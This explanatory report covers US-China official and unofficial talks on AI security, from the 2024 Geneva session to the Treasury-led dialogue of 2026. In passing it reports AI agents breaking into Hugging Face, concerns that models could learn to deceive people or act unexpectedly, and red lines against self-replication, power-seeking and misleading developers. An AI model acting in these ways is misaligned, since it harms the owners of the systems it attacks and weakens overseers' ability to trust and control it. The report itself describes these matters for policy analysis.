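# US-China talks on AI security

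## What the talks are about and how they began

The US and Chinese governments began official talks on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in May 2024, when delegations met for a day in Geneva. The talks lapsed for two years, then resumed in 2026 under President Trump, with the Treasury leading the US side. In September 2026 the two governments set up an official exchange that Washington calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "AI Dialogue". It covers AI security, meaning AI dangers that governments treat as matters of national security. Lost jobs, copyright and consumer privacy mostly fall outside it.

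### Models, dangers and kinds of talks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company that keeps such a model on its own computers and sells access to it can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. The developer loses that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), run it on their own machines and alter it, including its safeguards. The developer can't recall the downloaded copies. Borders offer little protection from either kind of model. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, pointed out that a model can do catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen.

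When officials in both capitals weighed a return to talks in May 2026, they had three dangers in mind, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished: attacks by non-state actors using powerful open-source tools, AI models that behave unexpectedly, and autonomous military systems. (A non-state actor is a criminal group, a terrorist group or an individual not acting for a government.)

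The attacks are a case of misuse, in which someone uses a working AI system to cause harm. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) gives as examples cyberattacks that paralyse critical infrastructure and new bioweapons that escape detection. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser and took part in much of the history below. Neither government wants terrorists to have such tools, but misuse is a harder starting point for talks than this suggests, because governments can misuse AI too. When American officials spoke of misuse in Geneva, they meant misuse by China.

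Loss of control is different because it can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that American experts ask whether models could learn to deceive people, or begin to take unexpected actions once they have tools, memory and an open environment to work in. These experts argue that governments cannot wait for a catastrophe before acting.

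In a military accident, a weapon or command system does something its operators did not intend, and the accident becomes dangerous when the other side mistakes it for an attack. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior US official described an exercise in which an algorithm's error causes a weapon to hit a plane and kill a foreign pilot. The players quickly realized that countries as suspicious of each other as the United States and China would not believe the algorithm was at fault.

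Those players belonged to an unofficial, or "Track 2", dialogue. Such dialogues bring together scholars, former officials or company staff, who do not speak for their governments and cannot bind anyone. Official talks, or "Track 1", are between diplomats and other serving officials. The lack of authority in unofficial talks is also useful. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in one such dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that it lets people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He added that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions of a single problem. Sullivan values unofficial meetings but thinks nothing can replace direct talks between governments.

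Official talks take place behind closed doors, and outsiders usually learn about them from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes separately. A point that appears in both readouts is fairly reliable. If only one government includes it, we know what that government wanted people to know, but not whether the other side agreed or even answered. Much of what anyone can say about the US-China talks comes from comparing the two readouts.

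### The unofficial dialogues

The best-documented of the unofficial dialogues began in 2019. That July, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, held a session on AI at an international forum. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, then suggested a US-China dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, described these origins in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a Brookings webinar with members of both teams. The first round took place that October. By January 2025 there had been eleven rounds, held in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, had by then led the American delegation for a couple of years.

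Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. One was that in an arms race, each country builds because the other is building, and both drift towards a conflict neither wanted. The other was that, in his account of nuclear history, useful norms took hold between two powers first and spread to the rest of the world later.

The teams published nothing for the first few years. Early on, each side wrote memos setting out how it thought AI systems fail, which Meserole rated among the most useful things they did. If either side believes that the other's planners do not understand how unreliable a system is and will field it anyway, it has an excuse to cut corners itself. Once each side had read the other's memos, that excuse was harder to make. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution in California, wrote scenarios in which it was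 impossible to tell which country had caused an accident. At in-person meetings, the organisers put Americans and Chinese on the same team.

The two sides kept having trouble with terminology, so they started a glossary. American and Chinese experts each supplied their own definitions instead of trying to agree on shared ones, and readers can compare them. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* records that the teams discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", in Munich in February 2024. They published the first batch that August and, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), have added to it twice since. Dong Ting of CISS, who worked on the glossary, said that a term like "meaningful human control" was worth discussing even without a common definition, because the discussion showed where the two sides' ideas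 of risk differed.

They did disagree, notably about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people in every area. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, had the impression that his Chinese colleagues doubted it would come soon, or at all. Dong said the reasons were partly philosophical and partly practical, and that many Chinese researchers and companies concentrate on useful applications. This matters for the talks because people who do not expect very powerful AI have less reason to worry about losing control of it.

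By spring 2024 the Brookings and CISS teams had agreed that armies should use AI-enabled weapons in line with international law, in particular the rules that attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not do disproportionate harm. They also agreed that such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that people, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams urged their governments to address unintended military escalation, AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, and the use of AI to make dangerous pathogens. They wanted some way for each government to clarify its intentions when a fake video from one country starts to circulate in the other.

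Another group, the one in DefenseScoop's report, included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. It moved from definitions to standards for testing military AI, and then to how one country could come to trust the other's investigation of an accident with an AI weapon. At one meeting, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent and, when the Americans objected, asked whether that would mean one dead American. The former US official who told the story thought the Chinese official might have been joking. According to Mint, a further channel grew out of Henry Kissinger's visit to Xi in 2023. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research chief, leads the American side, and the Chinese participants include people from Tsinghua and major AI companies.

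The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a different sort of gathering. They bring together leading scientists from many countries, and the subject is AI itself more than relations between Washington and Beijing. The first took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023; ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the authors of its statement. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the boldest text to come out of any of these meetings, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its signatories wanted governments to make sure that no AI system would:

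- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

To uphold the red lines, the scientists called on governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and on developers to prove that their systems would not cross them. They also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. *Scientists Call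 for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a third meeting, in Venice that September, on enforcement and preparing for AI emergencies.

The clearest match between the scholars' ideas and government policy is human control of nuclear launch decisions, which Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024. Kahl presented that as a result the dialogue could be proud of, but it is hard to know how much credit the dialogue deserves. Before the Geneva session, Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Reuters) reported that the State Department was already pressing China and Russia to match American declarations on the same point, so Washington did not need scholars to suggest the idea. The scholars may have made it familiar in Beijing. The five red lines had less visible effect, as neither government mentioned them in its Geneva readout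 two months later.

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden's staff wanted a recurring dialogue with China on AI and an understanding that neither country would connect AI to the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations as China director at the National Security Council (the White House's foreign policy staff). Beijing at first showed no interest, which an American account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes to unhappiness over export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The account says Beijing agreed to talk when it saw that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership and that it would give up little by talking.

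The unofficial dialogues may also have helped. An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the summit's results without them, because officials on both sides had to be comfortable with such a technical subject before they would raise it with their leaders. The participant was judging his or her own work, but the explanation is plausible.

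Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, but their governments described the planned talks differently to their own publics. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives the agreement its own sentence and says the talks are meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among several areas for dialogue and cooperation, next to a working group on narcotics, and gives no purpose for them. It also reports at some length Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were holding back China's development. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the Chinese wording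 on the AI talks was vaguer than the American.

### The Geneva session

The first meeting took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had agreed to hold it when they met in Beijing that April.

Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Their delegation included staff from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither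 government listed its defence ministry.

American officials played down the meeting in the days before it. According to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024), they told reporters that they sought no joint statement or particular results, only an exchange of views on the technical risks of advanced AI, each country's domestic response to them, and the role of international governance. They would not say whether nuclear weapons would come up, but they said American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation".

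Both sides published readouts the next day. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management. It also said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, also described a constructive exchange on risks, but added that China wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and had expressed a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in the field.

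The two texts have little in common beyond saying that AI carries risks as well as benefits and that the two sides had explained how they deal with them. The White House left out the Chinese complaint about restrictions, and the Foreign Ministry left out the US charge of misuse. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in their Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. In a commentary, Geopolitechs guessed that she meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. It called the session a dialogue for the sake of dialogue, but counted it a success of sorts that the two governments could discuss AI calmly at all. Sullivan later wrote, similarly, that the session brought no significant results but that the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

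Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed to arrange a second session when they met in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, according to the Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The session never took place. Biden had less than five months left in office, and the negotiators were still working on the nuclear statement, which by Sullivan's account took more than a year to agree. After Trump returned to office, the second round "was not launched as planned", Chinese scholars wrote in Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). Lack of time explains much of this but probably not all of it, since two governments that had found the first session valuable could have held another before January.

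### Diplomats, engineers and chips

Doshi thinks Geneva yielded so little because Beijing put its Foreign Ministry in charge. He told the Wall Street Journal that it could have chosen a technical body such as the Ministry of Science and Technology. If the Chinese had been serious, he thought, they would have given the leading roles to the people who knew the technology best, as the Americans did. He also partly blamed Washington for accepting the arrangement, saying it "didn't really hold them to that as much as we should have". In Singer's starker account, the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

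The delegation lists only partly support Doshi's claim. China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator all attended. The American leaders worked on technology, but at the National Security Council and the State Department, which are not technical bodies either. Beijing's choice of department within the Foreign Ministry does support Doshi. Geopolitechs noted that the ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance, but Beijing chose the department that manages relations with the United States instead. That suggests Chinese leaders saw the Geneva talks mainly as part of the relationship, with AI safety second.

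There may also have been no obvious better choice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution that can test AI models and also has authority over national security. A science ministry could have explained how a model fails, but it may not have been able to commit China to anything.

China's own complaint is that American policy holds back its technology. Xi told Biden at Woodside that stifling China's technological progress was a way of containing the country and depriving its people of their right to development. Yang's delegation raised this again in Geneva, and Wang Yi told Sullivan in August to end the "economic and technological suppression of China". On this view, it is odd for Washington to ask for cooperation on AI safety while trying to keep China from building advanced AI. Geopolitechs, whose writer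 had attended several expert meetings between the two countries, reported that most Chinese experts cared more about this than about catastrophic risk. Some of them also thought China was ahead on regulation. Chinese companies already had legal duties on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation, whereas the United States relied on voluntary promises and an executive order that might not survive the election. The American experts at those meetings wanted to know whether China took the gravest risks seriously.

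In response to the Chinese complaint, American officials say that chip restrictions protect national security and should not be bargained over in a dialogue on safety. That position ruled out discussion of the subject Beijing cared about most before the delegations arrived, so it was fairly natural for Beijing to send the people who manage the relationship, with instructions to protest. Hass, who once ran China policy at the National Security Council, blames poor preparation. He called the session "shambolic", saying the two sides came with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting could achieve. This seems the better explanation because it accounts for both complaints. More engineers on the Chinese side would have improved the technical discussion, but the two sides would still have disagreed about the purpose of the meeting.

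### The gap of 2025

The new administration showed little interest in the subject at first. According to ChinaTalk, Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked AI safety and said they would concentrate on winning. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, an April 2025 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, described the results of the official talks up to then as modest and identified the nuclear statement as the main advance.

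Scholars from Brookings and CISS kept meeting, and held their twelfth round in Munich in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump's inauguration. They proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine, as Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records. By June 2026 they had held fourteen rounds.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term. The meeting was mostly about trade and produced the trade truce, which limited tariffs and export restrictions on both sides. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi saw "good potential" for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, and wanted the "competent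 departments" to talk more. The ministry did not name the departments or give a date. Its summary of what both presidents agreed covers the economy, trade, energy "and other fields", along with exchanges between their peoples, but does not name AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) opened with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and the treatment of American chip companies.

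Chinese scholars have since claimed more for the Busan meeting than the ministry's published account supports. The Fudan scholars wrote that both sides had expressed a commitment to cooperation on AI, and Sun Chenghao of CISS made much the same claim in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Trump may have said something similar at the meeting, but in the ministry's account the idea was Xi's, and Trump's reported remarks do not mention AI.

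The diplomats who had met in Geneva did not hold a second session in 2025, even after the Busan meeting. Trade negotiators did meet often that year, and the Fudan paper gives this as the practical reason they became responsible for AI the following spring.

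## The Treasury channel: who negotiates and how summits are prepared

Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary and a former hedge fund manager, runs the American side of the AI talks. His counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade delegation. The two were already meeting regularly about tariffs, rare earths and soybeans when they added AI to their agenda in 2026.

### How a finance ministry got the job

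Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that Bessent sought a larger part in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure open to attack. Their concerns included the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to pay each other. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026. Private alternatives could not handle all of that if Fedwire went down.

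Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, made the danger more pressing because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. In April Bessent discussed it with Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and the heads of the largest banks. Bessent told CNBC (2026) that by mid-May the Treasury was working with the 11 biggest banks on weaknesses in their systems and planned to share the data they collected with smaller banks.

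Mueller credits Bessent with steering the administration away from its hands-off approach over the following months. He helped shape the executive order on AI that Trump signed in June, which set up voluntary reviews of advanced models and put the Treasury in charge of a new cybersecurity clearinghouse. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that he defended the order at a Senate hearing on 3 June and disputed that the White House had scaled it back from earlier drafts. Later that month he called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy".

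Bessent was also one of the lead US officials on China. By his own count in May, he had met He Lifeng eight or nine times. When Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, asked why a Treasury secretary should handle AI talks, a senior official answered that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, "are the point guys on China". That reason is unrelated to AI and fits the Fudan scholars' explanation that the trade negotiators got the subject because they kept meeting.

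The arrangement became public on 6 May 2026, a week before Trump flew to Beijing. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Bessent was leading the American side of the proposed talks and that Beijing had not yet named his counterpart. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, a summary of the same Journal report, adds that Liao Min, a vice finance minister, had so far been involved for China. A vice minister ranks well below a cabinet secretary, so Liao was probably handling preparations until Beijing chose someone more senior.

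### Preparing the summits

Before Trump and Xi meet, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng work out what the two presidents can announce. "The Chinese don't like any surprises," Bessent told CNBC from Beijing on 14 May. Bessent and He Lifeng had met for about three hours in South Korea the day before, as Trump landed in China. Stratfor's *China, U.S.: Summit Prep Points to Limited Trade Accommodations, Taiwan Friction* (2026) lists their topics as tariffs, semiconductors, rare earths, agriculture, aerospace, energy and the conflict with Iran.

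In the same interview, Bessent said the two "AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models. He thought China would discuss this only because the United States was ahead.

Over the rest of the year the negotiators spoke before each summit, in person or by video:

| Date in 2026 | Setting | Negotiators | Next summit |
|---|---|---|---|
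| 13 May | South Korea, about three hours | Bessent, He Lifeng | Beijing, 14–15 May |
| Late July | Video call, more than an hour | Bessent, Greer, He Lifeng | Washington, 24 September |
| 20 September | New York, several hours | Bessent, Greer, He Lifeng | Washington, 24 September |
| Early November | Video call | Greer, He Lifeng | Shenzhen, November |

Both video calls dealt heavily with trade. In July, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026), Bessent pressed Beijing to keep its promises on rare earths and American farm goods. He also discussed two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. According to the Associated Press (2026), Greer repeated these complaints in November, and the Chinese side objected to American trade restrictions.

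The AI talks started late. Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but in July Reuters' *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* cited five people who expected them in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Four of the five said Bessent would lead. The other participants, the agenda and the location were still undecided.

The July report also said that Beijing wanted a technical exchange rather than a political one, a notable change after Geneva. But Beijing's priorities were only partly technical. It wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future frontier models, and whether Washington would restrict Chinese open-weight models. Engineers can explain what Mythos can do, but they could not have answered for the US government on whether to restrict Chinese models, which is a political decision.

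By early September, two sources expected a dialogue in the middle of the month, according to Reuters' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. It would be the first official dialogue under Trump devoted exclusively to AI. The Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks carried out with AI, and had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They also planned to raise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They accuse Chinese companies of doing this with American models. Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the AI talks in preparatory meetings and saw them as a major result for the summit.

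A White House official told Reuters that "there is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". This turned out to be true in a narrow sense, since the negotiators met on the 20th and discussed trade as well as AI. The official may have been avoiding a commitment while the date was uncertain, or playing down the safety talks. The sources were wrong that the meeting would be only about AI. That would have been the more important change, because such a meeting could have had its own delegation, whereas this one used the trade negotiators.

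Beijing had not yet decided who would lead its side either. He Lifeng was the obvious candidate because he is Bessent's counterpart in protocol. The alternative was Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors and sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven-man body at the top of the Communist Party. One source thought that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science minister, might also attend. Those two had just met at a G20 gathering on innovation in North Carolina, and Kratsios called the meeting "great". At a separate G20 meeting that week, Bessent described his own exchanges with the Chinese on AI as "limited".

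Outsiders helped with the preparation. Craig Mundie, who co-chairs one of the unofficial dialogues, sounded out Chinese contacts on the American proposals. In late August, officials and private experts discussed limits on AI at a meeting in Beijing, a mixed format known as "Track 1.5". Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, took part and wrote about the meeting on social media.

### New York, 20 September

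Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng in New York on a Sunday, four days before the Washington summit. Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, also attended and said a working group would continue the next day. Curi and Caputo's sources expected several hours of talks on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic matters, with a flexible agenda. Neither the American nor the Chinese press accounts of the day name Kratsios or Yin among the participants.

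In a statement before the meeting, Bessent said he was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks and "bifurcation of our two systems", presumably meaning a split into separate American and Chinese technology systems. He expected to cover both open-weight and closed models.

The United States proposed a mechanism for each government to notify the other of incidents affecting national security, and a dialogue to reach "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Bessent told reporters after the talks that the two sides had agreed to set up the dialogue. He described the notification mechanism only as an American proposal, but the presidents endorsed it within days. Greer said American export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI.

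Officials spent the rest of the day on trade. Greer said they had "operationalised" the Board of Trade, which is meant to lower barriers on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Bessent said officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing", according to *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026).

China's version was much shorter. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has AI in the headline, but the text describes the meeting as consultations on "economic and trade issues" and names the leaders of both delegations. It ends with a single sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." It mentions neither a new dialogue nor a notification mechanism.

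That evening, the two readouts together confirmed only that the two sides had talked about AI. Chinese officials had wanted more than talks and had been asking for an AI result for weeks, but a short readout left the announcement to Xi four days later. On 24 September, state television reported in a single headline that China's Commerce Ministry had called the New York exchange the first dialogue on AI between the two countries and that the eighth round of trade consultations had produced agreements. The Chinese government seems to have treated AI as a new subject within a trade round, even though it gave the exchange its own name.

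In a television interview on 21 September, Bessent said officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI dangers and what to do if something went wrong. He said the two sides would first have to agree on which dangers mattered most, and suggested AI agents that nobody can control and non-state actors, including those who carry out cyberattacks. He also said AI companies must answer for what their systems do, and held OpenAI's management responsible for a July incident in which agents running on the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

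In the interview, on the morning after the first AI session, Bessent discussed both the dangers of AI and the prospects for tariffs. He said the two sides had talked about the trade truce, which was then due to expire on 10 November, but he did not say they had extended it.

### The speech of 10 November

Bessent made his longest public statement on the dialogue in New York on 10 November, at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organisation that promotes exchanges between the two countries. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes his prepared remarks.

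He used the administration's new term for AI, "superintelligence" or SI. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, and how they keep human judgment in command. He mentioned the agreement to alert each other to serious incidents, then warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

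In New York in September, the Americans had proposed notification and a shared view of threats. Bessent was now adding tests before release and human control. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), China's public summary of the dialogue mentions neither addition. Both were American expectations for the next session, and it was unclear whether China shared them.

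Beijing had hinted at its own agenda. Around the start of October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, quoted a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said the two countries had very little time in September and so planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary proposed that they define what counts as a major risk, set rules for reporting incidents, and make AI part of wider exchanges that include China as a full participant and involve more countries. The first two items would have been familiar to Bessent. The call to involve more countries echoes China's position in Geneva.

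At the dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said joint efforts to improve AI governance were indispensable, according to etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026). But AI was a fairly small part of the evening. Much of Bessent's speech concerned tariffs, the American trade deficit and the need for China to consume more of what it makes. The Associated Press report on the event did not mention AI.

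### The November session

The two governments had promised another exchange in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that brought Trump and Xi together, EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

The meeting in Shenzhen may have been the session. Bessent had said in September that officials would meet there, and Reuters reported before the trip that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. But when Bessent described the results on television on 20 November, he spoke of what the two presidents had agreed, mainly on human involvement in military decisions. Reports of the interview mention no meeting of AI delegations.

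Two Chinese-language publications described the session as upcoming. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue takes the stage"), a Taiwanese newspaper report from around 21 November, says both sides had confirmed the next dialogue for the 27th. It adds that their teams had discussed the agenda and participants several times, online and in person, and were preparing the session within the framework of the trade consultations. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), an opinion piece of 24 November, has a photo caption that also says the next dialogue is due that month. The caption is weak evidence, since an editor may have copied it from an older article. UDN is more specific but doesn't say who confirmed the date.

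As of 6 December there is no known readout, list of participants or press report of a session on 27 November or any other day that month. Postponement looks somewhat more likely than a secret meeting. The officials could have met quietly, since China gave its first AI exchange only one sentence and a second could easily pass unnoticed. But if Bessent had led a second session, he would probably have talked about it. After New York he spoke to reporters the same day and went on television the next, and after Shenzhen he was on television within days. There had also been an earlier delay, when the four to eight weeks he gave in May became four months.

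### Was the Treasury a good choice?

The Treasury's main advantage is that Bessent can reach the people who decide. Bessent could settle something with He Lifeng on a Sunday and have both presidents endorse it on Thursday. He was also one of the few cabinet members at Trump's side in June when the president discussed global AI standards with company chiefs at the G7 summit. Biden's officials took six months to get from the Woodside summit to the Geneva talks, which produced nothing the leaders could announce. Bessent took four months to get from Beijing to New York and came away with the outline of an incident channel. That is only somewhat faster, and it is easier to agree on a channel than on rules for what goes through it.

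Sources told Curi and Caputo that private firms and operators of critical infrastructure trust him, and that he helped calm relations between the administration and Anthropic after the company fell out with the Pentagon. This trust is useful for the talks because a company's own staff will often be the first to notice an incident, and Washington can't tell Beijing about it unless they report it.

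Because the Treasury is responsible for finance, it has a stake in at least one of the dangers under discussion, criminal attacks on payment systems. Both countries depend on electronic payments, so neither government wants such attacks, and officials can discuss them without revealing anything about weapons. Bessent also chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, so he is used to distinguishing ordinary business from national security.

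The department is weaker on the technical side. It has an AI Transformation Office, a chief AI officer and a working group on AI under the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators, all of which deal with AI in finance. U.S. Treasury's *FSOC 20260519 AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) covers smaller banks' access to AI, awareness of the technology among directors and bank examiners, fraud, and who is liable when an AI agent makes a purchase. Paras Malik, the chief AI officer, has said in a U.S. Treasury release that the challenge is now putting AI to work at scale. These are sensible concerns for a finance ministry, but they give its staff little practice in judging whether a model might deceive the people testing it or help someone make a pathogen.

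Bessent could borrow experts from other departments, and perhaps he has. The public statements give no staffing details, even for the incident channel. Military questions are more awkward for him. When CNBC asked him in May about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he said he would not speak for the Department of War. Yet in November he was the one who told the public that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this appeared in no written statement after the summit. A Treasury secretary's televised recollection is a weak basis for a rule that commanders on both sides would have to follow.

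Other departments would also have brought problems, partly because the American choice of lead department influences the Chinese one. If the State Department led, its natural counterpart would be the Foreign Ministry, and Rush Doshi blamed the poor results in Geneva on that ministry's leadership. But the State Department has experience with arms control, so it would be better suited than the Treasury to lead talks about nuclear weapons or military accidents.

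Commerce has more technical expertise because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, led the AI discussions at the G20 gathering in North Carolina. But Commerce also decides which chips China may buy, and Beijing would almost certainly ask about licences at every session. Bessent can decline to discuss them. When CNBC asked him in May about sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies, he called that "a Commerce Department function". That answer became less convincing in November, when he commented publicly on the new limits on chips and remote access. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also had to play down his earlier talk of differences with Lutnick over the limits.

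The White House science office looks like the best match for the subject. Kratsios knows AI policy and gets on with Yin, whose ministry is the kind of technical body Doshi wished Beijing had sent to Geneva. But Kratsios is an adviser, and neither he nor a science minister could promise much on behalf of the companies, banks and armed forces that an agreement would affect. In June he had also accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing from an Anthropic model, although Bessent made similar accusations in July and still got his meeting.

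Reports have linked three Chinese finance and trade officials to the 2026 talks: Liao Min, Li Chenggang and He Lifeng. The science and industry ministries and the internet regulator all sent people to Geneva but have been much less visible since. Shortly before the New York talks, however, the regulator publicly warned of "extreme" risks of losing control of AI. Ding Xuexiang outranked He Lifeng and knew the subject better, but Washington may have made him a less likely choice by putting forward its Treasury secretary, whose Chinese counterpart was already in place. Neither government put its technical officials in charge of the New York talks.

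None of this would matter much if the AI dialogue had its own calendar and staff. Technical deputies could meet between summits, while Bessent and He Lifeng handled the decisions that need political authority. That seems better than moving the whole dialogue to another department, which would give up the Treasury's access without solving the shortage of expertise elsewhere. So far, however, the AI talks have followed the trade schedule. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the officials who would have to preserve it are also supposed to be discussing AI.

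## What the leaders agreed in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The September meeting in Washington produced the only AI agreement that both governments are known to have put in writing, and it is three sentences long. In May, only China announced a result on AI, and in November each president spoke about safety in his own terms.

### Beijing, 14–15 May

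On 17 May the White House published a list of the results of Trump's trip, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). It covers aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran, North Korea and two new bodies for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

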